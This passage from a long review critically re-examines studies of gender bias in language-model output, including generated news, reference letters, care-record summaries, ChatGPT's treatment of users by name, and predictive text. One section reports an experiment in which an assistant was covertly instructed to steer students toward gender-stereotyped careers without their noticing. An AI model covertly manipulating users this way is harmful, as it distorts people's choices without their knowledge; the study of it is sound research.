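The same researchers gave the models a fixed list of adjectives and asked for the ten that best described a person, such as a 20-year-old doctor named Joseph or Ashley. In most of the languages, the models chose words for outstanding ability more often for men and communal words more often for women. The researchers then reversed the task for ChatGPT, which had to choose "he" or "she" to complete a sentence about the most intelligent or most empathetic person the speaker had ever seen. ChatGPT again paired words for outstanding ability mainly with men, and it paired words about looks mainly with women.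 With communal words, it chose "he" and "she" almost equally often, so the link between women and warmth depended on which way the researchers ran the test.

### Women's share of generated news

News allows a different kind of control, because a headline fixes the event that the article has to cover. In *Bias of AI-Generated Content*, Fang, Che and colleagues (2023) collected 8,629 articles that *The New York Times* and Reuters published between December 2022 and April 2023. They gave the headlines to seven models and compared each generated article with the original. They used the human articles as the standard because equal shares of words about men and women would often be wrong. For example, a report on the men's football World Cup should contain more words about men.

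Fang and colleagues made the comparison at three levels. For words, they measured what share of gendered words, such as "she" and "he", were specific to women. For sentences, they scored the sentiment of those about women. For whole documents, they calculated how much the gender-related topics concerned women.

| Model | Articles in which women's share of gendered words fell | Average fall in those articles | Articles in which sentiment towards women fell | Articles in which women's share of topics fell |
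|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 73.9% | 39.6 points | 42.6% | 37.6% |
| GPT-2 | 69.2% | 43.4 points | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| GPT-3 (curie) | 56.0% | 26.4 points | 40.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 56.1% | 27.4 points | 41.8% | 28.7% |
| ChatGPT | 56.6% | 24.5 points | 39.5% | 25.9% |
| Cohere | 59.4% | 29.7 points | 45.9% | 29.9% |
| LLaMA-7B | 62.3% | 32.6 points | 48.9% | 35.9% |

All seven models reduced women's share of the words in more than half of the articles, but in six of them the sentences about women became more negative in fewer than half (39.5 per cent for ChatGPT). Fang and colleagues conclude that all seven models discriminate against women, but the sentiment results give little support for that. If anything, the newer models tended to mention women less than the journalists had, without describing them more harshly.

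The average falls in women's share of words cover only the articles in which that share went down, so ChatGPT did not cut women's words by 24.5 points overall. The percentages in the first column also cover only originals that contained at least one word specific to women. Originals with no such words could only have gained some, but they are left out of the count. A model whose shares varied at random around the journalists' would therefore still appear to lose women's words. ChatGPT's share fell in 1,158 articles, which is 57 per cent of the 2,045 in that column but only 32 per cent of the 3,594 in its overall word-level score. This effect is less likely to explain the losses for Grover and GPT-2, because they are large, but the evidence of a net loss for ChatGPT is weak.

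Fang and colleagues also asked the models to write as a journalist who believed in androcentrism, the view that men are at the centre of things. ChatGPT refused in 89 per cent of cases. Women's share of the topics fell in 60 per cent of the articles it did write, compared with 26 per cent under the ordinary prompt. Sentiment towards women fell in 47 per cent, compared with 40 per cent, and the size of the fall did not change significantly. The androcentric prompt mostly changed whom ChatGPT wrote about and had little effect on its tone towards women. However, the sentiment comparison uses only 173 articles, and the headlines ChatGPT agreed to write about may not be typical.

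The models had to cover the same event as the journalists, so differences in subject explain less of the change in tone than they would in open-ended text. But the study compares women in generated text with women in human text. Without the same figures for men, it can't show whether the models treat the sexes differently, because a model that wrote more blandly about everyone would also show a change in sentiment towards women.

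### Reference letters from the same biography

Reference letters allow a direct comparison between women and men with the same career. In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) took biographies from Wikipedia and changed the name and gender in each to produce a female and a male version. They had ChatGPT and Alpaca, a small open model, write a letter for each version, which gave them 6,028 usable letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca. Classifiers then labelled every sentence as formal or informal, positive or negative, and agentic or communal, and the researchers compared the percentages in women's and men's letters.

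The men's letters scored higher on all three measures, contrary to the usual finding that models write more positively about women. For ChatGPT, the difference in positive sentences was very unlikely to be chance (t = 5.93), but for Alpaca the evidence for a difference was weak (t = 1.47, p = 0.07). The gap in agency was clear for both models, with t values of 10.47 and 8.42.

A t value grows with the number of letters, so a large one does not mean a large gap. If half of ChatGPT's letters were for women, its t values correspond to gaps of about 0.15 standard deviations in positivity and 0.27 in agency. Both gaps are fairly small, but the one in agency is nearly twice as large.

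The biography fixes the person's career, but the model can still use different parts of it in each letter. In one pair of letters, a sentence about the woman praised her kindness and willingness to help, while the matching sentence about the man predicted that his experience in the food industry would help him thrive. Both sentences are positive, but the first is about character and the second is about work, which a reader choosing a chef would probably find more useful. Such differences in subject could explain some of the gap in positivity, and the published comparison cannot separate them from differences in tone.

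Wan and colleagues also tested whether sentences the models made up showed more bias than the letter as a whole, using a program to flag sentences that the biography did not support. They report that the invented sentences were more positive in men's letters and less agentic in women's, and describe this as an amplification of bias. But they tested only whether men's invented sentences scored higher than the full letter and whether women's scored lower. Where a test failed, its p-value was 0.99 or 1.00, which means that the difference ran strongly the other way. For both sexes, then, the invented sentences were more positive and less agentic than the full letter. This does not show that they widen the gap between women and men.

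In a smaller test with no biography, ChatGPT wrote 120 letters based on a name, age, gender and occupation. Masculine and agentic words were more common in men's letters, with odds ratios of 1.25 and 1.18, while feminine words and words about private life were more common in women's (0.85 and 0.84). Words for ability and leadership were only slightly more common in men's letters (1.08 and 1.07), and professional words were equally common in both.

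### Agency and persuasion behind a positive tone

Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, later tested the classifier that measured agency in these letters and found that it labelled only 66 per cent of sentences correctly. To train a replacement, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite sentences from biographies in an agentic and a communal version. After two people checked the labels, 3,724 sentences remained, and the new classifier reached 92 per cent accuracy.

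Wan and Chang also tried to detect agency with a sentiment program, but it was right only 52 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. They illustrate the problem with two generated biographies of athletes. The man has finished marathons and triathlons and always pushes himself to the limit, while the woman enjoys sharing her love of dance and helping others find theirs. A sentiment program labels both as positive and finds no bias, but the agency classifier separates them. Agency and topic overlap in this example, because the man's biography is about competing and the woman's is about teaching. A teacher's biography would probably contain more communal sentences whatever the teacher's gender.

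The LABE (Language Agency Bias Evaluation) benchmark consists of 5,400 prompts for biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters, with names that suggest a gender and a race. Each text's score is its percentage of agentic sentences minus its percentage of communal ones. ChatGPT, Mistral and Llama 3 all produced more agentic text about men than about women in all three kinds of writing. The gap appeared within each racial group, and the reviews that ChatGPT and Llama 3 wrote of Black women professors had the lowest agency of all.

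Wan and Chang conclude that models show more gender bias than human writers. They compared generated reviews of professors with real student reviews, but they had no human-written reference letters, so they used letters that ChatGPT and Alpaca had written for the earlier study as a substitute. Both sets of letters were therefore machine-written, one from full biographies and the other from brief descriptions. Comparing them suggests that models rely more on stereotypes when given less information about a person, but provides little evidence about human referees.

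Telling the models to avoid the bias had erratic effects. When Wan and Chang added an instruction to show no bias in language agency across gender or race, the men's lead in ChatGPT's biographies of Black people rose from 3.4 to 18.7 percentage points. In its reviews of white professors, a 5.6-point lead for men became a 16.8-point lead for women. Wan and Chang stress these failures, but on average across the three kinds of text, measured gender bias fell by more than half for ChatGPT and Llama 3 and rose by about a third for Mistral.

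Text can also differ in how firmly it addresses women and men. *Who Gets Which Message?*, a 2026 audit of climate messages, controlled for topic more strictly than these earlier studies. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large each wrote 440 short messages for or against clean energy, one for every combination of gender, age group, American region and theme, so each message to women had a counterpart to men with the same position, theme, region and age group.

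The audit's persuasion index adds three quantities. Agency is the number of verbs that show someone in control minus the number that do not, divided by their total. Certainty is calculated in the same way from words such as "will" and "must" on one side and "might" and "perhaps" on the other. The third quantity is the number of commands multiplied by 0.1.

| Model | Persuasion index, to men / women | Certainty, to men / women |
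|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.56 / 0.33 | −0.06 / −0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.12 / −0.01 | −0.18 / −0.32 |
| Mistral Large | 0.23 / 0.17 | −0.14 / −0.26 |

All three models hedged more when they wrote to women. The difference in the full index was statistically significant for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 but not for Mistral Large. The other components of the index were less consistent. Only GPT-4o showed a significant gap in agency, and Mistral Large gave slightly more commands to women than to men.

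Sentiment scores would have missed nearly all of this, because a hedged message can be as positive as a firm one. The correlation between the persuasion index and VADER's sentiment scores was −0.05 for GPT-4o, 0.11 for Llama 3.3 and 0.02 for Mistral Large.

On the single theme of support for climate policy, GPT-4o's messages to men expressed more approval than its messages to women (0.46 against 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1) but less optimism (0.19 against 0.28). Llama 3.3's messages to women expressed about twice as much caring as its messages to men. All three emotions are positive, so a single score for positivity would largely miss these differences. Each comparison covers only 20 messages per gender. With 28 emotion categories, three models and two themes, about eight of the 168 comparisons would pass the usual test of significance by chance. The audit lists 25 that passed, so most are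 probably real, but it is impossible to tell which.

### UNESCO's finding of bias against women

A UNESCO finding published in March 2024 seems to contradict the studies in which women get the more positive text. *Challenging Systematic Prejudices* (2024), by UNESCO and IRCAI, an artificial intelligence research centre under UNESCO's auspices, examined GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. It found that the models linked gendered names with stereotypical roles and produced sexist or negative content about women. One of the models described women in domestic roles four times as often as men, according to Workplace Insight's *UNESCO study reveals evidence of regressive stereotypes in LLMs* (2024). The models tended to associate women with words such as "home", "family" and "children", and male names with "business", "executive", "salary" and "career".

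Most of this is a finding about topic, and it can be true of the same texts in which women have the higher sentiment score. In the invented example above, 70 per cent of the texts about women and 30 per cent of those about men concern family. A researcher who counted roles would report that the model confines women to the home, and one who averaged sentiment would report that it writes more warmly about them. Both would be right, and the imbalance in roles would be the main cause of the warmer average. Both kinds of result have been reported for the Llama 2 family of models. Meta's tests, which used different prompts from UNESCO's, found that Llama 2 wrote more positively about actresses than about actors.

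The sexist content needs another explanation, because it is negative in tone as well as in its view of women. The average can be high even if a few texts are hostile. If 95 per cent of a model's texts about women scored 0.50 and 5 per cent were abusive and scored −0.80, the average would be 0.435, still well above the men's 0.36 in the example. The results also depend on the prompts, as the ToxiGen results for Llama 2 showed.

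Word counts and sentiment scores cannot settle whether portraying women in domestic roles is bias against them, because that is a judgement about favourability. UNESCO and IRCAI treat the pattern as harmful to women, but the same counts could also be described as bias against men, whom the models seldom portray as fathers or carers. The argument for UNESCO's reading is that careers bring pay and authority, so a text that leaves women out of them repeats a real disadvantage.

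### Which comparisons of sentiment control for topic

A study controls for topic when it compares the tone of texts about women and texts about men on the same subject. Most of the studies keep part of the prompt the same, which is a weaker control because the model can still write about different subjects.

| Study | The same for women and men | Free to differ | Comparison of tone |
|---|---|---|---|
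| Huang and colleagues, sentence openings | The opening, apart from the name | Everything after it | Yes, but without direction |
| Dhamala and colleagues, *BOLD* | The profession, acting | The people, the openings and what follows | Yes |
| Huang, teacher evaluations | The subject taught | What the evaluation discusses | Distinctive adjectives only |
| Wan and colleagues, reference letters | The biography | Which parts of it the letter uses | Yes |
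| Fang and colleagues, news | Nothing between women and men; the headline matches each article to its original | How the article covers the event | With human text about women |
| Ding and colleagues, dialogues | The wording of the prompt | The topic, which is the result | None |
| *Who Gets Which Message?* | The theme, position, region and age group | Details within the theme | Separate emotions |

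The study of climate messages comes closest to a full control, but it compares emotions rather than overall sentiment, and the gender is that of the audience, not of a person in the text. Among the studies that score the tone of full texts describing women and men, the one on reference letters is the best controlled, and it found a more positive tone in letters for men. That result comes from 2023 models, and even the newest models in the table date from 2024.

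None of these studies splits its sentiment gap into a topic part and a tone part. For some, this would take little extra work. Wan and colleagues, for example, had already labelled every sentence of their letters as positive or negative, so they could calculate both parts if they also labelled each sentence by subject, such as work, character or private life.

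## Summaries of real records, real chats and writing with people

A model has less freedom when writing a summary than a reference letter, because everything in a summary should come from the original text. But it can still treat women and men differently in which facts it keeps and how it words them. Both matter in social care, where a person's notes can cover decades and a busy worker may read only the summary.

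### Care records of older people

Rickman (2025) looked for such differences using real records from a London local authority, in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*. Social workers wrote the texts between 2010 and 2020 as short portraits of older people's needs. Rickman started with the records of 3,046 people and kept portraits of 200 to 500 words. He removed duplicates and any text that would not describe a comparable situation if the gender were changed, such as one that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence.

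Meta's Llama 3 made a copy of each text with the spelling corrected, then rewrote that copy with the gender swapped. Rickman discarded pairs whose versions differed in the number of sentences or words per sentence, ignoring gendered words. This left 617 pairs, 361 from texts about women and 256 from texts about men. The people in the texts had an average age of 82.5.

Four models then summarised both versions of every text. Two were benchmarks from 2019, Google's T5 and Meta's BART, and two were from 2024, Google's Gemma and Llama 3 itself. Each model wrote six summaries of each version, with different length limits, making 29,616 summaries in total.

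Rickman first tested three sentiment-scoring programs on the original records. The two versions of a record described the same needs, so any consistent gap between their scores had to come from the program. One program, based on a model called DistilBERT, failed this test. In the appendix to an earlier working paper, Rickman gives effect sizes of 0.33 and 0.39 for its gender gap, compared with less than 0.02 for the other two. If he had used only the DistilBERT program, he could have found bias in summaries from an unbiased model.

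The two remaining programs were SiEBERT, which labels each sentence positive or negative, and Sheng and colleagues' regard classifier. The table shows the average score of the women's summaries minus that of the men's, on a scale from 0 to 1. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Regard | SiEBERT | More positive about |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | −0.004 | +0.009* | Depends on the program |
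| T5 | −0.005* | −0.010* | Men |
| Gemma | +0.007* | +0.042* | Women |
| Llama 3 | −0.002 | −0.006 | Neither |

Most of these gaps are tiny. The largest, Gemma's on SiEBERT, is roughly four more positive sentences per hundred for women. The two programs' ratings of how positive the summaries were also barely correlated (0.09).

To explain the scores, Rickman counted words related to four themes. The original texts used these words equally often for both sexes, so any imbalance came from the summaries.

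| Theme | Gemma, women / men | Llama 3, women / men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 / 15,065 | 13,696 / 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 / 3,623 | 2,930 / 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 / 2,014 | 1,854 / 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 / 22,153 | 14,958 / 14,767 |

Gemma used significantly more words for men on the first three themes, while Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any. BART used more subjective language for men, and T5 showed no significant differences by theme. Gemma's gaps were modest on average, with one extra word about physical health for every five or six summaries of men's records. The test treats each word as a separate observation, although there were six summaries of each version of a record, so it probably overstates how certain the difference is. But Rickman found the same pattern for Gemma, and again no difference for Llama 3, in about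 400 invented case notes.

The differences were larger for individual words. Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. "Text" appeared 5,042 times in women's summaries and 2,726 times in men's, because Gemma more often began a woman's summary with a statement that the text described her needs. Men's summaries more often began with the man and his condition. Mentioning the text first also leaves less room for the facts when a summary has a length limit. No word differed significantly by gender in Llama 3's summaries.

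To check whether the extra conditions in men's summaries were invented, Rickman searched every summary for any of 54 medical terms that did not appear in the original record. He found only 18 cases across the four models, 11 for women and seven for men. Gemma had therefore left out women's conditions rather than invented men's.

### How leaving out illness can raise a sentiment score

One of Rickman's pairs concerns a person who went into hospital after a fall. Gemma's summary for the man lists delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while its summary for the woman mentions a "healthcare journey" and "subsequent health complications". SiEBERT was trained on reviews and social media posts, where words for illness and incapacity usually occur in negative sentences, so leaving them out will tend to raise a summary's score.

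In a care record, though, those words help show what a person needs. Councils allocate care according to need, and a manager who reads about delirium and two infections has more reason to act quickly than one who reads about complications. The man's summary therefore makes a better case for help, even though the woman's is worded more positively.

Praise can also be a reason to give a woman less care. Gemma used "despite" 753 times for women and 478 times for men, often to say that a woman was coping in spite of her impairments. In one pair of summaries, the man has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, while the woman is independent "despite her limitations".

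Gemma's overall results fit this explanation, since its summaries of women scored higher on both programs and contained fewer words about health. But Rickman compared averages and did not test whether the individual summaries that left out more health problems scored higher. Longer summaries, which have room for more problems, scored lower on SiEBERT but higher on regard, so omitted illness explains the SiEBERT gap more convincingly than the regard gap.

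The other models do not show the pattern. T5 wrote more positively about men, although its counts of health words did not differ significantly between men and women. The gap may come more from pleasant details, since T5 used "happy" 472 times for men and 346 times for women, and "gardening" 25 times for men and never for women. Gemma also used "happy" and "able" more often for men, so it did not simply describe men as worse off.

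No care workers read the summaries, so it is still unknown whether any of this would change the care that people receive. Rickman argues that an in-person visit should correct some first impressions, but probably not all. Gemma and Llama 3 are similar in size and came out in the same year, yet their results differed, so a council cannot rely on a test of one model when it buys another. Google and Meta have since released newer versions of both.

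### ChatGPT and the name of its user

In the care records, the gender was that of the person described. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study done at OpenAI, instead varied the gender of the person asking. It tested whether ChatGPT answers the same request differently when the user is named Ashley rather than Anthony. If Ashley asks for a reference letter for a male colleague, the study counts this as a woman's chat. The person asking and the person described are the same only when people ask about themselves, such as for help with their own CV.

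ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 per cent of chats at the time, usually because its memory feature had stored it. One request in the study was for "5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested education projects more often when the user's name was Ashley and engineering projects more often when it was Anthony. The difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some", so a single prompt is a poor guide to how a model treats women and men in general.

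The researchers took about 1.1 million English requests from ChatGPT's paying users and sorted them into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or giving career advice. They used only the first message of each chat, because a different first answer would have changed what the user wrote next. They then attached names typical of women or of men to the requests and had six OpenAI models answer them.

People had not written their private chats for researchers to read, so Eloundou and colleagues removed personal details and had GPT-4o read and rate the chats. Staff saw only totals and general descriptions. The examples in the paper and the chats they showed to human raters came from two public collections. These measures protected users, but outsiders cannot repeat the main analysis on the same data. The paper explains how to attach names to requests, so other researchers can run the test on their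 own chats.

#### How the rating works

The researchers gave GPT-4o a request and two answers, one written for a woman's name and one for a man's. They asked whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. They did not reveal which answer had gone to whom. When they did so in early trials, GPT-4o rated almost any difference as harmful, often even after they swapped the labels. GPT-4o rated every pair twice, with the answers in both orders.

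A stereotyped pair can still arise by chance. If both sexes get education projects half the time, a quarter of all pairs will consist of education for the woman and engineering for the man. Another quarter will be the other way round. The researchers therefore subtracted the second rate from the first. If a is the share of women who get education projects and b is the share of men who do, and GPT-4o flags every mismatched pair, the result is

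net rate = a(1 − b) − (1 − a)b = a − b

The rate is 0.36 − 0.16, or 20 per cent, when the shares are 60 per cent for women and 40 per cent for men. It is zero when the shares are equal, however much the answers vary.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, the researchers had a varied group of people judge 50 pairs from the public chats. For gender, the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the people's average was 0.86, and male and female raters gave similar results. Fifty pairs is a small sample, and the private chats may differ from the public ones.

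#### The rates and what they cover

Across random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 per cent for every model. It was higher for open-ended tasks, especially story writing, where the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2 per cent. The other five models stayed below 1 per cent on every task. The researchers also tested versions of some models from before reinforcement learning, a part of post-training that rewards preferred answers. These earlier versions had rates roughly three to twelve times as high as the later ones.

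For GPT-4o mini, rates were also about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory feature as when it came from a profile the user had written. GPT-4o rated GPT-4o mini's answers on nine criteria, including accuracy, clarity and politeness, and the researchers found no significant difference in quality between answers to women and answers to men.

A rate below one in a thousand is low for any one user, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. The rate also covers only harmful stereotypes. If ChatGPT were slightly warmer to every user with a woman's name, GPT-4o might not label any pair of responses as harmful, and the rate would stay near zero.

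A separate part of the study looked for any differences, harmful or not. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us* reports that users with female-sounding names got stories with more female main characters and more emotional content, while those with male-sounding names got slightly darker stories. This difference in tone resembles the sentiment gap in other studies, but here it depends on who asked for the story. It is also less certain than the stereotype rates. On two features of this kind, GPT-4o's judgements correlated with people's at only 0.48 for simple language and 0.67 for technical terms.

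OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, a summary for general readers, adds that the study dealt mainly with English and common American names, and that other information about users probably also affects the answers. The system card for GPT-5.6, a much later OpenAI model, includes the same kind of test, an evaluation of first-person fairness.

### Predictive text

Many people write with a model's help, and they can reject its biased suggestions or add biases of their own. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2026) studied this using predictive text like that on phone keyboards. The analysis covers 414 people, who each continued seven short stories on a phone. Of these, 340 saw up to three suggestions for the next word, and 74 wrote without any. The suggestions came from Llama 2, which was instructed to favour either a stereotype or its opposite, such as a male or a female president.

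People often resisted suggestions that went against a stereotype. Even when the model always suggested a female president, they wrote about more male presidents than female ones. But their own attitudes were not simply hostile to women. In a survey after the writing, they rated from 0 to 100 how their closest friends saw various groups. Straight women averaged 72.5 for warmth and straight men 42.8, while competence scores were nearly equal, at 69.4 and 66.4.

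In three of the stories, the opening sentence set the main character's gender by naming a student Abby or John, a teacher Mrs or Mr Brown, or a speaker at a town meeting Rebecca or Thomas. Baumler and Daumé scored these stories for sentiment and used Wan and Chang's classifier to measure agency. The table shows the gender gaps, in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics. An asterisk again marks a significant gap.

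| Story | Women's lead in sentiment, without / with suggestions | Men's lead in agency, without / with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Student | −0.02 / 0.27* | 0.34 / 0.19 |
| Teacher | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.57 / 0.38* |
| Town meeting | −0.09 / 0.04 | 0.42 / 0.42* |

Sentiment towards Abby and John was almost identical when people wrote alone, but the stories about Abby were more positive when people had suggestions from the model. The model was told to make the student competitive or unassertive, and no instruction told it to be kinder to Abby. Baumler and Daumé suggest that the model may have offered more positive words for Abby, or that people may have accepted such words more readily when writing about her.

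The evidence that suggestions widened this gap is weak. The group without suggestions was so small that a gap of 0.27 could easily have gone undetected. The two gaps differ by 0.29, with a standard error of about 0.26, so chance could explain the difference. In addition, the effect appeared in only one of the three stories.

In Baumler and Daumé's table, the gaps in agency are at least as large in stories written without the model's suggestions as in those written with them. The gaps were clearly significant only with suggestions because that group was more than four times the size of the other. Baumler and Daumé suggest, from this difference in significance, that the model's bias may have leaked into the stories, but people seem to have given the female teacher and the female speaker less agency even without its help.

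### Career essays by students

*Contaminated Collaboration*, the 2026 study of career essays, tested a much stronger influence. Its biased prompt told Llama 3.3 to steer both sexes towards stereotypical jobs without saying so. This halved the agency score of the model's own essays about women, but not of those about men. The study then examined whether an assistant with the same instructions would affect what students wrote.

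The 123 students, 89 of them men, were mostly in their final year at an English-medium university. Each read a short biography of a new graduate and wrote a career plan covering a suitable job, the graduate's strengths and the likely challenges. The biographies of women and men differed only in names and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, some with a neutral assistant and some with the biased one. They worked in a laboratory without other AI tools, and those with an assistant had to send it at least three messages. The score is the share of sentences the classifier labelled as agentic.

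| Students' essays | About men | About women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 |
| Neutral assistant | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 |
| Biased assistant | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 |

Essays about women had significantly less agency when students used the biased assistant than they did in either of the other groups, while essays about men did not differ significantly. Agency in the essays about women fell from 0.644 with the neutral assistant to 0.481 with the biased one, about half the fall in the model's own essays, so the students passed on only some of the bias. It is unclear from the scores whether they adopted the assistant's view of the person or copied its sentences.

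The jobs recommended in the essays also differed between groups. An essay counted as stereotypical if more than 60 per cent of American workers in the recommended job were of the subject's sex. In the biased group, 71 per cent of essays were stereotypical, compared with 45 per cent of those by students working alone and 39 per cent in the neutral group. Mostly female jobs made up 15 per cent of recommendations for women with the neutral assistant and 70 per cent with the biased one.

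None of the 42 students who used the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual. They rated its influence on their recommendations at 3.50 on a five-point scale, slightly lower than the 3.71 from students who used the neutral assistant.

This experiment shows what a deliberately biased assistant can do, but not that ordinary assistants do the same. An earlier German-language study found no gender bias in students' AI-assisted peer reviews, but the assistant itself had shown no measurable bias.

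*Contaminated Collaboration* also suggests that a neutral assistant may reduce the stereotyping that students would produce by themselves. The gap in agency was smaller with the neutral assistant than without an assistant, but mainly because the score for men was lower (0.676 against 0.750), while the score for women was almost the same. Neither this difference for men nor the small difference in stereotypical jobs was statistically significant. With about 20 essays for each sex in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

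## A language model as labeller of gender favourability

A researcher can ask a language model to judge directly whether a text is more favourable to women or to men. Sentiment programs score tone and agency classifiers score who acts, so neither shows this. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used a language model this way in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*. They published their prompts, coding rules and results, so a reader can trace the label from the question put to the model to the final statistic.

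### Predicting the results of experiments

A field experiment tests a treatment, such as job training, on people in their ordinary surroundings. Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could predict an experiment's results from a description of its design. They collected 276 papers published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024, which yielded 1,261 usable conclusions.

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus extracted each design and its conclusions, then wrote two false alternatives to every conclusion, one with the effect reversed and one with no effect. The alternatives to the conclusion that housing vouchers reduce employment were that vouchers increase employment and that the two are unrelated.

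OpenAI's GPT models then read the design and chose one of the three statements. Each model attempted every conclusion 20 times, and its accuracy for a conclusion was the share of attempts it got right. Random guessing would score about 33 per cent. With a basic prompt, the model had to answer straight away, while with a chain-of-thought prompt it first had to name the elements that would decide the answer. GPT-4o did best, averaging 75 per cent accuracy with the basic prompt and 78 per cent with chain of thought.

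Results for individual conclusions varied widely around these averages. The models predicted 71 per cent of the conclusions correctly almost every time and 18 per cent almost never. Chen and colleagues labelled the conclusions to find out whether their subject and slant could explain the difference.

### The labels

Claude 3 Opus also labelled the conclusions for topic, sentiment and favourability, using a separate prompt for each. Every prompt contained the conclusion and some background on the experiment.

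For the topic label, Claude divided 100 per cent among gender, ethnicity, social norms, ethical dilemmas, age, socioeconomic status and other topics. For sentiment, it labelled each conclusion positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). If a conclusion related to gender, Claude also chose one of four options for favourability.

| Option | Value in the analysis |
|---|---|
| Favourable to males or detrimental to females | −1 |
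| Neutral for both | 0 |
| Favourable to females or detrimental to males | +1 |
| None of the above | Not stated |

Chen and colleagues used the sentiment label for six topics but the favourability label for gender, where the two labels can have opposite signs. They counted a conclusion as pro-female if it was bad for men, and such a conclusion usually has negative sentiment. For example, "The factory closure lowered men's wages" would score −1 for sentiment but +1 for favourability.

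Two features of the topic prompt could inflate the share given to gender. The prompt instructed Claude to try not to give any topic 0 per cent, so a study of savings accounts could receive a gender share even if gender played no part in it. Its sample answer also began with "Gender: 45%", which might have pulled Claude's figures towards that number. The paper does not give the minimum gender share for a conclusion to count as related to gender.

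### The regression and its result

Chen and colleagues used a regression, a method that estimates how an outcome changes with several factors at once. In simplified notation, their equation was:

accuracy = β₀ + Σ βₖ × shareₖ + γ × (gender share × favourability) + Σ δₖ × (shareₖ × sentiment) + error

The first sum covers all seven topics and the second covers the six other than gender. The relevant number is γ. A positive γ means that the model was more accurate on conclusions labelled as favourable to women than on those favourable to men, and that the difference grows with the gender share.

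They ran the regression for three models with two prompts each.

| Model and prompt | Estimate of γ | p-value of γ | p-value of the whole regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | −0.031 | 0.897 | <0.001 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 0.478 | 0.057 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, basic | 0.125 | 0.647 | <0.001 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, chain of thought | 0.089 | 0.727 | <0.001 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, basic | −0.313 | 0.264 | 0.004 |
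| GPT-3.5 Turbo, chain of thought | 0.202 | 0.341 | <0.001 |

Only GPT-4o with chain of thought gave a result that was significant at the lenient 10 per cent level. Taken at face value, the effect is large. For a conclusion with a gender share of 60 per cent, a label of +1 would raise the predicted accuracy by 0.478 × 0.6, or 29 percentage points, compared with a neutral label, and a label of −1 would lower it by the same amount.

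But six tests give chance six opportunities. If favourability had no effect at all, each test would still have a 10 per cent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of six independent tests passed would be

1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47

or 47 per cent. The six tests are not independent, because they use the same conclusions and the same labels, so the true figure is probably lower, though it cannot be below 10 per cent. The chance that at least one of six independent tests would reach a p-value of 0.057 or less is 30 per cent.

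The regression as a whole gives further reason for doubt. Its factors together explain only 1.7 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o's accuracy with chain of thought, and it is the only one of the six regressions that is not significant overall. The 276 papers also supplied between four and five conclusions each, and conclusions from the same experiment tend to be similarly easy or hard. Chen and colleagues do not mention adjusting for this, and an adjustment would probably have raised the p-value.

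Chance is a less convincing explanation for the regressions as a group. They contain 42 terms that combine a topic with sentiment or favourability, and about four of these should be significant at the 10 per cent level by chance. Fifteen were, including four of the six for ethnicity and one for gender.

Chen and colleagues conclude that gender does not seem to be a biased topic in this task, but their estimates are too imprecise to establish this. For GPT-4o with the basic prompt, the 95 per cent confidence interval for γ, calculated from the published p-value, runs from about −0.50 to 0.44, which includes large effects in both directions.

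#### Why the topic coefficients cannot be read

The regression also cannot show whether a model was better or worse at predicting conclusions about gender in general. The seven topic shares add up to 1, so adding any number to the constant β₀ and subtracting it from every topic coefficient leaves the predictions unchanged.

The published constant is −0.240 for GPT-4o with chain of thought and 4.026 for GPT-3.5 Turbo with the basic prompt, which would mean impossible accuracies of −24 and 403 per cent. The gender coefficients, 1.006 and −3.628, offset these constants. Only adding the constant and the gender coefficient gives plausible accuracies, which are 77 per cent for GPT-4o and 40 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo on a neutral conclusion wholly about gender. The software was probably able to estimate the constant and coefficients separately only because some of Claude's shares did not add up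 to exactly 100 per cent.

Chen and colleagues found no significant evidence that topics alone affect accuracy, but their test could hardly have detected such an effect. If they had left out one topic, the coefficients for the others would have shown how each compared with it. This problem does not affect the estimates of γ.

### Accuracy and preference

Chen and colleagues suggest that the one positive result arose because GPT-4o tends to choose pro-female conclusions over pro-male ones. A model that always chose the statement better for women would produce a positive γ, since it would be right whenever women had gained and wrong whenever they had lost. But γ would also be positive if results that favoured women were easier to predict.

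The models' wrong answers could help to separate these explanations, but Chen and colleagues report only how often the models were right. For example, if an experiment found that a scheme helped men more than women, a model that wrongly chose the reversed statement would be predicting an advantage for women, while one that chose "no relationship" would not.

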